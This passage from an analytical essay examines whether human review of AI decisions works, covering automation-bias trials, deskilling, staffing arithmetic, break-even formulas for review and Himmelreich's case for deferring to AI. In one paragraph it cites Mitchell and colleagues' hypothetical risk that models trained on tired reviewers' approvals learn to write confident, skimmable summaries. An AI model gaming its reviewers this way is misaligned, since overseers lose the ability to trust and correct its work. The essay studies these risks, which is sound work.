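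Professionals can still be misled by AI errors after longer training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

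People can also learn a particular AI's weaknesses. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people which exam questions they would use an AI for, taught them which kinds of question it tended to get wrong, and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice.

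An earlier team found that similar lessons did not make people more accurate at answering exam questions with an AI's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that people may know the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. Lessons about AI are therefore of limited use to people who don't know the subject. The lessons also go out of date. On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers found five kinds of problem on which GPT-3.5 was unreliable enough to be worth warning people about, and these covered 38% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o they found one, which covered 11%.

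Feedback on one's own misses looks more promising. Between the two rounds of the silent-defect experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had done. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks targeted a particular requirement, and they recognised evidence of a defect more often when they saw it. Their confidence hardly changed. All participants received feedback, however, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

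The experiment also suggests that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it is consistent with the idea that one success is enough to restore trust. If so, employers would have to give feedback continually for it to work.

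Changing what reviewers see may be quicker than training them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights showed physicians where to look, which a skilled reviewer would have to work out unaided. However, they would stay green for any error that the other models also missed.

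## Displaced workers and the supply of skilled overseers

Training and feedback help only if an organisation has people to train. The fourth premise is that people with the necessary skills will be available, and AI seems to create a supply of them. When a system takes over claims processing, for example, the people who used to do it already know the work. A KPMG partner writing in Business Today calls such professionals a natural first pool of reviewers. Employing them as reviewers, if it worked, would ease both a safety problem and an employment problem.

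### How the old jobs compare with oversight

AI now does part of the work in call handling, routine claims, translation and junior programming. The table compares a typical job in each area with oversight work, though jobs vary a great deal between employers.

| Work | Producing or judging | Procedure or exceptions | Feedback | Subject knowledge | Authority to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
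| Call handling | Producing answers | Mostly a script | Within minutes, from the caller | Products and common complaints | Little |
| Routine claims | Judging files | Mostly rules, some odd cases | Slow, through appeals and audits | Deep, for one type of claim | Some, up to a limit |
| Translation | Producing text | Few fixed procedures | Often none, if the client can't read the original | Deep, in two languages | Full, within the text |
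| Junior programming | Producing code | Small tasks set by others | Quick, from tests and senior colleagues | Still growing | Little |
| Overseeing AI | Judging | Mostly exceptions | Often none | Enough to notice what is missing | Essential |

The claims handler's job comes closest. An experienced handler would probably notice at once that the refusal left out the refugee half of the rule, having dealt with refugees' claims before. A new entrant with the same screen, the same amount of time and a short course on AI errors would still see only a rule and a conclusion that fits it.

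Call handlers know which letters customers misread and what people usually mean by a vague question, so they may be good at noticing when an AI has answered the wrong question. But many call centres tell handlers to pass unusual problems to a supervisor, so even experienced handlers may have little practice in deciding the kind of case an overseer has to decide.

Junior programmers bring the least skill to overseeing AI. In the experiment with silent defects, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Junior programmers normally become advanced by writing code, the work the AI has taken over.

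People also learn less from oversight than from most of these jobs, because they get less feedback on their mistakes. A call handler soon finds out that a caller is still confused, and a junior programmer's faulty code fails a test or comes back with comments. But a reviewer who approves a wrong refusal usually hears nothing more about it, so even a well-matched recruit may stop improving after the move.

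Many translators have already moved from writing translations to checking them. In this work, called post-editing, they correct a machine's draft against the original. Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for a fresh translation because it is supposed to take much less work. Translators can easily spot a clumsy sentence, but they will find a missing "not" in a fluent one only by comparing the two texts line by line. Low pay per word gives them a reason to skip that comparison.

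### How many reviewers an office needs

Suppose a benefits office employs 100 caseworkers who each decide 20 cases in a seven-hour day, spending 21 minutes on each. The office then has an AI decide all 2,000 daily cases and a person review each decision. If a review takes five minutes, the reviews take 10,000 minutes a day, which is work for 24 people. If a review takes 21 minutes, the office still needs all 100.

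Between these extremes, the share of jobs that survives equals the review time divided by the old handling time. An office that allows ten minutes per case, about what a careful reading of the file takes, keeps 48 of its 100 caseworkers. More thorough review employs more of the displaced workers, but the AI then saves less money. An employer who bought the AI to cut costs will be drawn towards the five-minute review, which leaves 76 caseworkers needing other work.

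Reviewing would employ more people if cheaper decisions led to more of them. With four times as many cases, five-minute reviews would occupy 96 people. A benefits office can't expect four times as many claimants, but a software company's customers may well want more programs once programs cost less.

Most displaced workers will probably have to look elsewhere for work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that roughly 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move into growing work with little or no retraining. Part of the problem is that roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. An employer that required a law degree for reviewing claims, for example, would exclude many of the people who know the claims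 best.

### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are an early test because AI chatbots took on their simplest work first. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines in 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

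In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Some of those jobs may involve checking an AI's work. Half of the workers who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Some economists expect AI to increase offshore call work. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily once language is less of a barrier. Any such increase had not stopped the worldwide decline by October 2026.

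People in the industry say that the remaining jobs are becoming more like oversight. According to ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026), Indian outsourcing firms are hiring for sensitive conversations and unusual cases, and new jobs are appearing in which people supervise AI agents and review their quality. The article cites a report by Cresta, a company that sells AI to call centres, in which AI resolved 9% of customer conversations alone and worked with people on 76%. The forecasts come from executives who sell AI or outsourcing, and none gives the number of supervisors a call centre needs. But they suggest that call handlers are getting more practice with unusual cases, which would make some of them better candidates for oversight than the table implies.

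### The people nobody hired

Recent US figures suggest that employers are taking on fewer new workers, whereas the hope that displaced workers will become reviewers assumes that AI pushes out experienced ones. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mainly from people employers never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

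A company that stops hiring juniors still has enough experienced staff today who could review AI decisions. The shortage appears years later, when those people retire and nobody has spent a decade learning the work. Retraining can't fill this gap, because someone who never got the job has no experience to bring to reviewing.

The Independent Singapore's *AI is putting key entry-level jobs at risk for workers without degrees* describes the same problem for people without a college degree. The Brookings Institution and Opportunity@Work found that about 11 million of them held "gateway" jobs that are highly exposed to AI, such as customer service or tax preparation. These jobs have traditionally led to better ones. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work asks what will happen to the employers who have relied on hiring workers with experience from these jobs.

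By contrast, researchers at the University of Maryland and the job-listing company LinkUp analysed 155 million US job postings and found no sign that AI adoption went with fewer postings, according to a press release in North Dallas Gazette, *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026). Entry-level postings rose to 6% of the total in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the hiring surge after the pandemic. However, a posting isn't a hire, and the number of entry-level postings can fall while their share rises if total postings are falling from their peak. The Burning Glass estimate is also weak, because its size depends on how far the old trend would have continued. It is therefore uncertain how much AI has reduced junior hiring, but neither set of figures suggests that large numbers of experienced workers are becoming available as reviewers.

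### A career, or someone to blame

The writer Cory Doctorow raises a harsher objection, that such jobs mainly assign blame. On this view, the employer wants a person to sign off on each decision so that this person, rather than the company or the AI's maker, answers for a mistake. The clerk who approves 500 decisions a day without seeing the files fits this description, since the approval does little except put a name on each decision.

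The KPMG partner in Business Today concedes that people see little career value in reviewing, which makes it hard to attract people with the judgment the work needs. The partner proposes making it a career, with credentials, visibility and a path into jobs in risk, AI governance or product design. People who understand both the business and the AI's behaviour would then be valuable as leaders. This is a consultant's proposal, and the article gives no example of a company where it has worked.

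Checking other people's work can be a respected career. Auditors and building inspectors do it, but they hold qualifications that outsiders recognise, and they can refuse to sign. A reviewer is in a similar position if they have time to read the file, their rejections stand, and their employer counts the errors they catch. Without these conditions, giving reviewers a better job title won't address Doctorow's objection.

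### Losing a skill by supervising it

Even a well-chosen reviewer may not stay good at the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge explained that operators who only monitor a process lose the skills they once used to run it by hand, because those skills need use and feedback. When the automatic controller fails, the person who takes over is out of practice, and the situation is probably an unusual one. Bainbridge also saw that the first people to monitor an automated plant do well because they used to run it manually, which later operators will not have done.

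In the first year, all 24 reviewers in the benefits office are former caseworkers. If two of them leave every year and the office replaces them with people who have never decided a claim, no former caseworkers will be left after 12 years. The review figures may look fine for much of that time.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens to people who oversee AI agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a long sequence of actions that the person must follow as it runs, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. These are reasons to doubt that people will adapt, but they can't show that people won't, and Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports of fading attention.

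Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could make the AI worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. If a reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat the approvals as evidence of good work, the next model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The reviewer then has even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

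*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually lose the ability to notice when a clause is missing. Readers already miss omissions more often than other errors, so lost practice would do the most damage there.

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, worry more about beginners than about experienced surgeons. An experienced surgeon can treat an AI's plan as a second opinion and compare it with years of cases, which a trainee may not have. In their example, an AI immediately classifies a complex fracture near a joint and recommends how to fix it, and the trainee becomes good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. The paper is an editorial and reports no new data.

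### The colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using such a system, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations afterwards.

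That is a fall of about a fifth, in doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. If it reflects lost skill, then extensive experience does not protect people for long. But according to *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), other researchers have disputed the causal interpretation in published correspondence, and the study now carries a corrigendum. Bauer uses the study only as one data point among several.

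The study observed doctors at several hospitals and did not randomly assign them to use AI. The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If 40% of patients have adenomas and doctors detect them in 71% of those patients, the rate is 28.4%. If doctors then used the AI mainly on higher-risk patients, perhaps only 31.5% of those they examined without it would have adenomas. With the same skill, the doctors would find adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show a real loss of skill unless the patients were similar in both periods.

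The study therefore supports testing experts regularly without AI, but it is weaker evidence of how much skill they lose. A trial that randomly assigned experienced doctors to months of work with or without AI, then tested them all unaided, would give stronger evidence.

### Learning with an AI's help

Randomised trials have so far tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them, a question that matters most for future overseers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a library (a set of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the ideas behind it.

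The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the researchers describe as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. Seven participants who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones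 may have learned more regardless of approach.

The trial lasted about an hour, so it does not show what people remember months later or how they would do as reviewers. Participants put questions to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that do the whole job, since people then spend no time thinking about what to ask.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to test learning. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in the right order, first without help, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, and finally without help again. Each request to the AI revealed one object's correct position and cost a small part of the participant's bonus.

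All three groups improved with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people who had no AI, by 1.66 for those who paid more for its help, and by 1.32 for those who paid less. Given the size of the groups, these differences could easily be due to chance. In the final round, the three groups were equally accurate, but those who had paid less for help took longer.

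Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help gained more skill. The number of requests was not related to skill gains once the researchers accounted for this effort. These findings are correlational, since the researchers did not assign anyone to try harder. They also found that people's speed and accuracy with the AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI would likewise overestimate what they can do without it.

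*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of people practising for elite-level skills, reports a real shift in practice style between cohorts of learners. The shift is in a direction consistent with practising with AI, but the study does not establish that AI caused it.

### A model of how much practice is enough

How much hands-on work would keep people's skills from fading? Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, built a simple mathematical model of this. It describes a worker who is less skilled than the AI. The worker stays involved in a share h of the cases, and the AI handles the rest alone. From one period to the next,

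change in skill = (1 − π)(α − s) · [φπh − γ(1 − h)]

where s is the worker's skill, α the AI's, π the AI's failure rate, φ the learning rate and γ the forgetting rate. The first two factors only set the speed of change. The bracket determines whether skill grows or shrinks. Workers learn from cases in which they are involved and the AI fails, which make up a share πh of the total. They forget in proportion to the share 1 − h that they leave to the AI. Skill holds steady when the two terms are equal:

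φπh = γ(1 − h), so h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate, the formula becomes 1/(1 + π), where π is the AI's failure rate. People must then stay involved in 77% of cases if the AI fails on 30% of them, and in 99% if it fails on 1%. This matches Bainbridge's point that a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice to maintain their skills.

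In the benefits office, 77% would mean that people decide 1,540 of the 2,000 cases by hand and spend five minutes reviewing each of the others, which would take 83 of the original 100 staff. At 99%, it would take all 100. If the model were right, an office with a very reliable AI could not both keep its reviewers skilled and save labour.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A trainee who works through an ordinary claim, gets it wrong and sees the right answer has learned something, even if the AI would have decided that claim correctly. Singh and colleagues also consider other ways of learning, and their general formula gives very different shares, again with equal rates of learning and forgetting:

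| What people learn from | AI fails on 30% | AI fails on 10% | AI fails on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases the AI gets wrong | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| The same, plus a small fixed amount from every case | 69% | 83% | 90% |
| Only cases the AI gets right | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fixed amount in the middle row, one tenth of the learning rate, is illustrative. The assumption that people learn and forget at equal rates is also arbitrary. If they instead learn ten times as fast as they forget, the share in the main model falls from 77% to 25% at a 30% failure rate, but only from 99% to 91% at a 1% failure rate.

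The formula also uses the share of cases a worker stays involved in, but skill probably depends on the number. Suppose a caseworker who used to decide 20 claims a day now oversees 400. The formula would require the caseworker to stay involved in nearly all 400, but it seems more likely that 20 a day, or 5%, would keep the caseworker as skilled as before. Under the model, the caseworker would not have to do all of these cases by hand, because Singh and colleagues count thorough review as involvement. The model also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, which would be hard to reconcile with the colonoscopy result if that result is sound.

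Some versions of the formula look more precise than this. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, uses the model from Singh and colleagues to calculate h as 92% for radiology and 75% for software development. Bauer defines h as the share of cases that a person works through rather than just approves, which is stricter than the original definition. Bauer calls the calibration illustrative, and it draws partly on the disputed colonoscopy study. The model gives a good reason to expect that better AI will make skills harder to maintain, but employers should not use it to set quotas.

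### Keeping people in practice

The most direct remedy is to reserve some cases for people to decide. If the benefits office had its staff decide a random 10% of cases by hand and review the rest in five minutes each, it would need 32 people instead of 24. A random sample would include ordinary cases as well as strange ones. The office could also check the AI by running it on the same cases and looking into every disagreement.

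The AI may decide the cases used for practice better than a person would, and claimants shouldn't get worse decisions so that a reviewer can practice. The office can avoid this by having the reviewer judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, then comparing the two before any decision takes effect. Each case still takes 21 minutes, but an office without time to do this for every decision could do it for one in ten.

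Other remedies set aside time, rather than cases, for people to work without AI. Airlines have their pilots practise flying by hand, as the US aviation regulator urges. Vaishya and Vaish want similar "AI-off" assessments for surgeons in training. Trainees would form their own diagnosis and plan, look at the AI's, and then explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, partly so that an organisation always has someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. They also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue and the habit of deferring to the AI agent. According to Singh and colleagues, some institutions require people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, and Shell makes early-career employees frame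 a problem before they use it.

No trial has yet shown that any of these schemes keeps reviewers' catch rates up. The experiments on learning make it plausible that they would, since people who did more of the thinking unaided learned more. An employer could test this fairly easily by giving regular practice without AI to one of two groups of reviewers, planting errors in the work both groups check, and comparing their catch rates after a year.

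Practice maintains the skills reviewers already have, but new reviewers still have to acquire them. Business Today recommends deliberately rebuilding the apprenticeship, with periods of hands-on work, reviews done alongside the AI, and libraries of cases with planted errors. If the benefits office loses two reviewers a year and takes three years to train each replacement, it needs six apprentices at any time. If each apprentice decided 20 cases a day, together they would take 120 cases a day off the reviewers, and the office would employ 29 people instead of 24. Beginners are slower than that, and someone has to correct their work, so the office would need more staff than this estimate.

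Employers have limited reason to pay for training. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a company whose workers can't leave keeps them in practice only as a reserve for the AI's failures, so it invests less the more reliable it expects the AI to become. If workers can leave, a rival may get the benefit of the training. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1962 that trainees will bear the cost of general skills through lower wages while they learn. Singh and colleagues offer some hope. Workers like jobs that build their skills, so companies that can't compete on pay may compete by offering more chances to learn. But in the model this favours workers who are already skilled, because improving their skills is worth the most to them.

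Employers therefore have the least reason to spend their training budgets on beginners, who will have to become the next overseers. Companies in the same industry could share the cost through a levy, or a government could subsidise the wages of apprentices who learn to do the work unaided. Either scheme would need experienced caseworkers as teachers, and an office that waits until its last former caseworker has left will have to find them elsewhere.

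## Whether review still improves decisions as AI gets better

Even if the benefits office finds enough reviewers, trains them and keeps them in practice, its review could stop improving decisions as AI gets better, because reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. The fifth premise, that all this stays true as AI improves, depends on whether their corrections would still outweigh the errors they introduce.

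### The break-even point

Let p be the AI's error rate, q the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − q of the wrong outputs and spoils a share f of the correct ones, so the error rate after review is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f

Without review it is p. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil:

pq > (1 − p)f, which is the same as p > f/(q + f)

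A reviewer who catches half of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs breaks even when the AI's error rate is 3.8%. For 1,000 outputs, the sums look like this:

| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

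If an AI makes errors in 10% of its decisions, a reviewer who corrects half of them and spoils 2% of the correct decisions cuts the error rate to 6.8%. If the AI's error rate is 1%, the same reviewer raises it to 2.5%. The doctor who checked DocBot's treatment plans caught 60% of the bad ones and spoiled 5% of the good ones, so her review would reduce errors only if more than 7.7% of the plans were bad. If the hospital bought a better version with an error rate of 5%, its patients would be better off without her review.

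The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a new one, the break-even point becomes f/(kq + f). Suppose the benefits office reviews only refusals, so that a missed error leaves someone without money for rent and a new error pays someone who doesn't qualify. If the office considers a missed error ten times as bad as a new one, the break-even point falls from 3.8% to 0.4%, and a reviewer who increases the number of errors may still be worth having. If it considered a new error ten times as bad, review would help only when the AI was wrong more than 28% of the time.

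The formula also assumes that q and f stay the same as the AI improves. The catch rate may well fall, because easy errors tend to disappear first and reviewers have little reason to look for errors when they are rare. But the false override rate may fall too, since a sensible reviewer objects less often to an AI that is nearly always right.

Signal detection theory gives the best result a reviewer could achieve by adjusting how much evidence they require before changing an output. Such a reviewer would not add errors on average, but would prevent very few once errors became rare. Catching 50% of errors with 2% false alarms corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.05, and the threshold that produces those rates is close to ideal when 10% of outputs are wrong. When 1% are wrong, the ideal threshold is much higher. The reviewer would then correct only 11% of the errors and spoil about one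 correct output in 1,800, leaving 9.4 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 10. At five minutes per review, each error avoided would take about 140 hours of work.

People can adjust to an AI only if they know how good it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint results. If the worker overrates it, they withdraw effort too quickly, and over some range a better AI makes the joint results worse. If the worker underrates it, results still improve, but more slowly. The model has not been tested against data, but it gives a reason to tell reviewers the AI's measured error rate with each new version.

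### How much people can add to a stronger AI

A reviewer can improve on an AI only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between their errors in its conditions for complementarity. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the AI is wrong and the reviewer right in 4% of cases. If the reviewer is also wrong whenever the AI is, review can't improve any decisions.

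Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave questions on science, facts, long texts and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people without special expertise. The AI answered 68.9% correctly and individuals 43.5%, while the majority answer of up to three people was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew whose answer to take would have scored about 78%.

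Nobody has that knowledge, so the researchers wrote rules that chose between the two answers based on how confident the AI and the people were. The best rule scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, or about four more correct answers on 952 questions. When the rules used individuals' answers instead of the majority's, the gain was 0.3 points. The experiment was far too small to distinguish such gains from chance.

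The rules did so little because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An AI would be easier to supervise if it were less confident when it was wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence matched their correctness. The better the match, the more often the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone.

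Experts might have done much better than Xu's participants. The World Economic Forum article reports that people with doctorates score about 65% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, some of which Xu and colleagues also used. On Xu's selection, individual laypeople scored 38% and GPT-5-mini scored 68%. But the leading AI's score on GPQA has risen from 39% in 2023 to about 94% in 2026. Even if experts knew the answer to every question that AI gets wrong, they could correct it on only about 6% of the questions, and they would have to recognise which ones.

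Xu and colleagues found differences that a better rule might exploit. On one set of deception questions, people noticed social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats, and people beat the AI by only one question in 60. The experiment was also limited to choosing between two existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI who talk a problem through may arrive at an answer that neither had at first.

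### Results across hundreds of experiments

Studies often report that people do better with AI than without it. For oversight, the more relevant comparison is usually between the team and the AI alone, because an office that already has the AI wants to know what the person adds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined published experiments to make both comparisons, as they had done in 2024 with an earlier set.

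Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of scores within a group. A g of 0.5 means one group did half a standard deviation better on average.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
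| Team compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Human-AI teams beat unaided people but did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either party alone where the person was stronger (g = +0.46) and worse than the AI where the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). If that pattern holds, human involvement will go from improving results to worsening them on each task where AI overtakes people.

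Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its experiments from 2022 and 2023. Results in the new analysis varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting their numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Average performance also reveals little about the rare, serious errors that much oversight is meant to catch.

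Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments to test it. If dividing the work caused the better results, an office might gain more by giving people certain cases, or certain steps of every case, than by having them review the AI's finished decisions.

In a randomised trial with researchers, by contrast, people were still far ahead of AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science paper and look for errors in its code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code themselves.

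| | No AI | ChatGPT as assistant | ChatGPT in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The trial took place in 2024, so the third column is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The second column is more relevant to oversight. Teams with an AI assistant reproduced the results about as often as teams without one but found fewer than half as many major errors. The numbers varied a lot between teams, and the trial did not establish why the assistant had this effect. But the result suggests that using an AI assistant can make people worse at catching errors, even when the assistant is much less capable than they are.

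### Chess and software

Chess has come closest to the point where people add nothing to AI decisions. In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move and may consult engines, programs that calculate the best moves. For years, good players could improve on their engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes one such game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. An opening guide and the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to a drawn ending. Edwards instead moved a rook to reach an ending that was too far ahead for the engines to evaluate, and he won.

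Edwards says that engines based on neural networks changed this within about two years. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top-rated correspondence players now end in draws, mainly because both sides use powerful engines. According to a post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, the next world championship, which began in 2022, had 126 draws and no decisive games.

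Draws don't prove that the human contributes nothing. Each side has a person and an engine, so the games never compare a team with an engine alone, and chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough. In the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one contributor argues that players still find mistakes in opening books that computers don't easily spot. But if that still worked often against the best opponents, more of their games would have a winner. Computing power now seems to matter more. In *Human champion of computer chess* (2023), Edwards attributes Russian players' poor result in a team event mainly to sanctions that cut them off from high-performance computers.

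Chess suits machines unusually well because all the relevant facts are on the board and what counts as a win is clear. Software development has clear tests for some things but also many open questions about what to build. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*.

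This is good evidence that people still matter in software, but weaker evidence for review. A developer who tells an agent which feature to build has steered the change without checking anything. The figure doesn't show how many changes would have been wrong without a person, or how many errors people introduced. To find out, a company would need to let agents finish a random sample of changes alone in a safe test environment, then compare the faults in those changes with the faults in changes a person steered.

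### Committing in advance to defer

If a reviewer makes a good AI worse, it seems to follow that the reviewer should stop overruling it. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues for roughly this conclusion. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human oversight requires people who are good at overseeing AI.
2. People are bad at it, because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones.
3. They therefore follow the AI's advice least in the cases where it would help them most.
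4. So people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.
5. If they don't, third parties are permitted to make that commitment for them.

Himmelreich limits the conclusion to some situations. The first premise is a little too strong, since a poor reviewer can still help if the AI errs often or if a missed error would do serious harm. The second premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. The fact-checkers Agarwal and colleagues studied were overconfident, which fits the premise, but the physicians in the heart-sound trial had the opposite problem and gave up correct answers.

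The fourth claim also follows only if the AI outperforms the person, with or without its help, in the cases the commitment covers. In the heart-sound trial, a commitment to defer would have raised the physicians' score by nine points at first, while the AI was still reliable. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, it would have cut their score from 58% to zero.

So a change in conditions can turn a good commitment into a bad one. The AI might break, as in the trial, or parliament might change the rules on benefits. Himmelreich's comparison to Odysseus suggests an answer, because the crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A benefits office could likewise commit to defer to the AI only until the rules change, claims begin to look unlike those in the test, or the AI's accuracy on known cases drops. Somebody would have to watch for these events, but they would oversee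 the whole system and would not need to reopen individual decisions.

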